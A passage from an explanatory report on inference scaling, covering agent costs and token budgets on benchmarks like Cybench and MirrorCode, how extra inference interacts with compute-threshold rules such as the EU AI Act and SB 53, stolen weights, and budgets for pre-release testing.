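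GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements. METR estimated that the budget at which a human would have achieved as much as the agents was at most about $3,000. It also estimates that human work costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, so the agents' gain at that budget was only about 1.2%. Experiments on GPUs made up most of the cost of most runs, so much of the money was not spent on reasoning.

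Hitting a token limit is only weak evidence that the limit caused the failure. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model reached the limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises. Yet its success rate barely changed across the token budgets tried, including when the budget doubled from 2.5 to 5 million tokens.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) replayed finished attempts with a limit of $0.80 each to see which successes would have been lost. Success on Cybench rose with the budget, though unevenly across models and tasks, while results on a test of defensive investigation did not improve meaningfully. An attacker in an exercise like Cybench can confirm its success by capturing hidden text, but an investigator searching records of an attack often can't confirm that it has found the right evidence, so further searching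 may just add irrelevant material. AISI likewise finds the strongest gains where agents can check their own work.

When one long attempt stops improving, several shorter ones may still help. joelbkr observes in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that performance on a single attempt usually levels off when plotted against the logarithm of time, but that more independent attempts can match the result of a larger budget. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiments, splitting a budget among parallel attempts worked best for question answering and worst for tasks such as programming, where each new attempt has to redo the work of the last.

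### Improvements that need little new training

Generating more tokens is only one way to improve a finished model's performance. In a survey that predates o1, Davidson and colleagues estimated the compute-equivalent gain from better prompts, access to tools, programs that pass work between several copies of a model, methods for choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on better data. According to Epoch AI's summary, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a typical improvement raised performance on the relevant benchmarks as much as 5 to 30 times more pre-training compute would.

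The methods' one-time compute was below 10% of pre-training compute in every case, and often below 0.1%. Most of the methods left inference compute unchanged, but some increased it by up to about 100 times. If a method used 100 times more inference compute to get the full 30-fold gain, r for pre-training compute would be 2/1.48, or about 1.35. A better prompt that uses no extra compute has no exchange rate, because it shifts the whole inference curve.

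Each estimate comes from benchmarks on which the method was expected to help, so 5 to 30 times is not a general gain. The estimates also can't simply be multiplied together, because a model that has learned through RL to check its own work may gain less from a program that tells it to.

### How a later jump can happen

Users can sharply increase a model's capability by spending more on inference. They can do this from the day of release, limited only by their budget and by how much inference the model can use. A hospital, a criminal group and a mathematics department may therefore get quite different abilities from the same model. A tester with a large enough budget can discover such a gain before release.

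Falling prices give more people access to the same ability, but they add nothing new for the best-funded users, who could already pay for it. One of the largest tasks in MirrorCode cost $2,600. If the price fell five- to tenfold a year, the same task would cost between $26 and $104 after two years. Much of the measured fall in prices comes from cheaper successors, so it may take a new model to make an old ability affordable.

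Developers can also turn inference compute into training compute by running a model with far more inference compute than usual and training its successor on the results. In his February 2025 essay for Forethought, Ord describes how a company might generate many proofs or programs, keep the ones that pass a check, and add them to the next model's training data. For essays, which no program can reliably judge, it could use several rounds of editing and assessment. The successor may then give every user, with an ordinary amount of inference compute, results that the older model achieved only with much more.

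In principle, a company could repeat this many times, as AlphaGo Zero did with its search. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) says that the lack of visible success with language models is a reason for caution about the idea. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for such a loop exist, because developers increasingly train small models on large amounts of data, and small models need less compute to produce outputs. Relative to the size that would make best use of their training compute, models have shrunk by a factor of about 0.58 a year. But companies would also build small models just to serve customers cheaply, so this is weak evidence that they are doing this.

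### Rules based on training compute

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need closer supervision. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 uses 10^26, together with a revenue threshold. These laws assume that a model's training compute roughly indicates what it can do.

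Ord's objection is that inference can lift a model above its class. His essay offers a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

This is an r of 1/0.7, or about 1.4, for pre-training compute. At that rate, a model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference would perform like one trained with nearly 10^27. The next table shows how much extra inference the 10^24-operation model would need to match larger ones, using Ord's value and the two ends of Forethought's range.

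| Performance of a model trained with | r = 1 | r = 1.4 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 10x | 25x | 100x |
| 10^26 operations | 100x | 630x | 10,000x |
| 10^27 operations | 1,000x | 16,000x | 1,000,000x |

The top row is well within what users already do. The bottom row is at the limit of what Villalobos and Atkinson thought possible. They expected a combination of techniques to replace at most two or three orders of magnitude of training compute.

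For a user with only a few questions, even a very large increase in inference compute is small compared with the compute used in training. Ord's rough figures for a model like GPT-4 are 10 trillion tokens of training data and 1,000 tokens per answer. Making one answer 10,000 times longer brings it to 10 million tokens, a millionth of the training data. A company that did this for every customer would match the number of tokens in the training data after a million questions. The thresholds are therefore weakest against someone who wants a small number of very good answers, for example about making a weapon.

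Ruiloba Portilla replies that the gains from more inference compute level off and that training still limits what a model can achieve. In his data, models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. He concludes that training compute thresholds remain useful but should allow for gains from inference. He wrote the analysis for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and place those above 10^22 under supervision.

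His evidence that returns flatten comes from much smaller budgets than those where AISI found its largest gains. In his GPQA Diamond comparison, even the group with less training used only an estimated 8,000 tokens per question. AISI allowed 50 million per cyber task, some 6,000 times as many, and the latest models were still improving at that budget. His data also leave out repeated sampling, which he acknowledges is a gap. The benchmarks he used consist mostly of questions with short answers, on which models may gain little from using more than a few thousand tokens.

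The other half of his argument is stronger. The results from McFadyen and colleagues fit it, since newer models reached higher scores at large budgets, although they differ from older ones in more than training compute. If the most heavily trained models also make the best use of inference, a threshold still identifies the most capable ones. But models just below the threshold can do more as people find better ways to use inference.

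RL poses a separate problem for these rules because it raises capability while adding little to total training compute. In Ord's illustration, the step from o1 to o3 raised that total by only about 9%, which would hardly have changed where the model stood relative to a threshold on total operations. MIRI's proposal addresses this by separately banning post-training runs above 10^23 operations, roughly what Epoch AI estimates Nvidia used for RL on Llama-Nemotron Ultra. But if r is 0.5 for RL compute, a developer stopped at that limit could match the effect of ten times more RL by using about three times as much inference compute.

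Ord's position softened between the two papers. In the essay, he wrote of "breaking" the strategy of compute thresholds, while the GovAI report says inference scaling will complicate it. The report gives two reasons for keeping the thresholds: models with large training budgets also benefit from inference scaling, and methods for using more inference tend to plateau.

It also considers two changes. Regulators could add a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations, for models whose post-training prepares them to use a lot of inference, though this would make the rules less clear. Or they could rely more on tests of what a model can do with a large inference budget. According to Ord, the AI Act would permit relying on such tests, since it lets the EU's AI Office designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, but SB 53 would not. The code of practice that accompanies the AI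 Act already requires developers to take inference compute into account.

Heavy inference compute is easier to count when its outputs are used for training. Ord writes that the AI Act treats inference during training as training compute, so it counts toward the threshold. But the Act's duties apply only when a company places the model on the European market. A developer could keep its strongest model for internal use, and outsiders might not know that it existed. Ord therefore suggests requiring companies to disclose their current capabilities, and sees some merit in regulating companies instead of individual models.

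### Copies, costs and stolen weights

The GovAI report also suggests that a powerful new model would have a smaller immediate effect if its ability came mostly from inference rather than pre-training, because fewer copies could run at once. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has estimated that the chips used to train a leading model could afterwards run millions of copies of it. If each copy needs 100 times more inference to reach a given level of ability, the same chips can run only tens of thousands.

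Ord expects the first systems that match people at a job to be expensive for the same reason, possibly more expensive than the people. That would give governments and safety researchers some time to study the systems before they became widespread. The evidence so far is mixed. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a program in MirrorCode for a small fraction of an engineer's pay, but on the NanoGPT speedrun people were the better investment above about $3,000. High costs may delay the use of AI for the hardest work but do little to slow it elsewhere.

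Stealing a model's weights becomes somewhat less attractive if inference accounts for most of the cost, because the thief still has to pay for the chips to run it. Openly released weights become less valuable to ordinary users for the same reason. But weights become more valuable to someone who needs only a few answers, since running costs hardly matter and more models can reach the necessary level. Inference scaling could therefore reduce the commercial value of stolen weights while increasing the danger from some kinds of misuse.

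Inference is also easier than training to spread among many data centres. Ord expects this to weaken policies that rely on watching the largest sites, checking cloud companies' customers, or controlling chip exports.

### Testing before release

A test with a small budget can miss abilities that users will later find. Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer, which means restricting a model if foreseeable improvements would take it to a dangerous level, even if it has not reached that level yet. The inference curve gives a way to estimate part of the buffer. If the curve is straight over the range in question,

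later score = tested score + b · log10(k · g^t)

where k is how many times more money users spend per task than the testers did, g is the factor by which prices fall each year, and t is the number of years. With a b of 10 points, users who spend ten times as much, and prices that fall fivefold a year, the score after two years would be 24 points higher. The formula covers only the effect of more tokens. It leaves out better tools and further training, and it fails wherever the curve bends.

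Testing at large budgets is affordable for short tasks. McFadyen and colleagues used 71 cyber tasks. At $10 per attempt, five attempts at each would cost about $3,600 per model. Testing is less affordable for long projects. The main MirrorCode ranking has 30 tasks with three attempts each, and allows up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt.

AISI is working on a "minimum informative budget", beyond which a model no longer solves new tasks. Irregular proposes looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a $2 attempt succeeds 5% of the time, a $10 attempt 40%, and a $50 attempt 50%. The cost per success is then $40, $25 and $100. The $10 budget is the cheapest way to get the task done, which matters for judging whether criminals would find it worthwhile, but the model reaches a 50% success rate only with the $50 budget.

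The token budget also affects estimates of progress. AISI kept the limit of 2.5 million tokens for its time horizons so that it could compare models over several years. For models released in the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. METR's earlier work on time horizons used limits high enough for success rates to level off, but it is unclear how to apply that approach to a model that keeps improving as the limit rises. *CT0* (2026), which presents a model for cybersecurity, argues that a Cybench score without a stated budget "measures the budget as much as the model".

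Even with a large enough budget, testing one version of a model may not show what the next can do. After its first report on Claude Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version that Anthropic had developed under the same name. The newer version completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack, in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier one. It also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.
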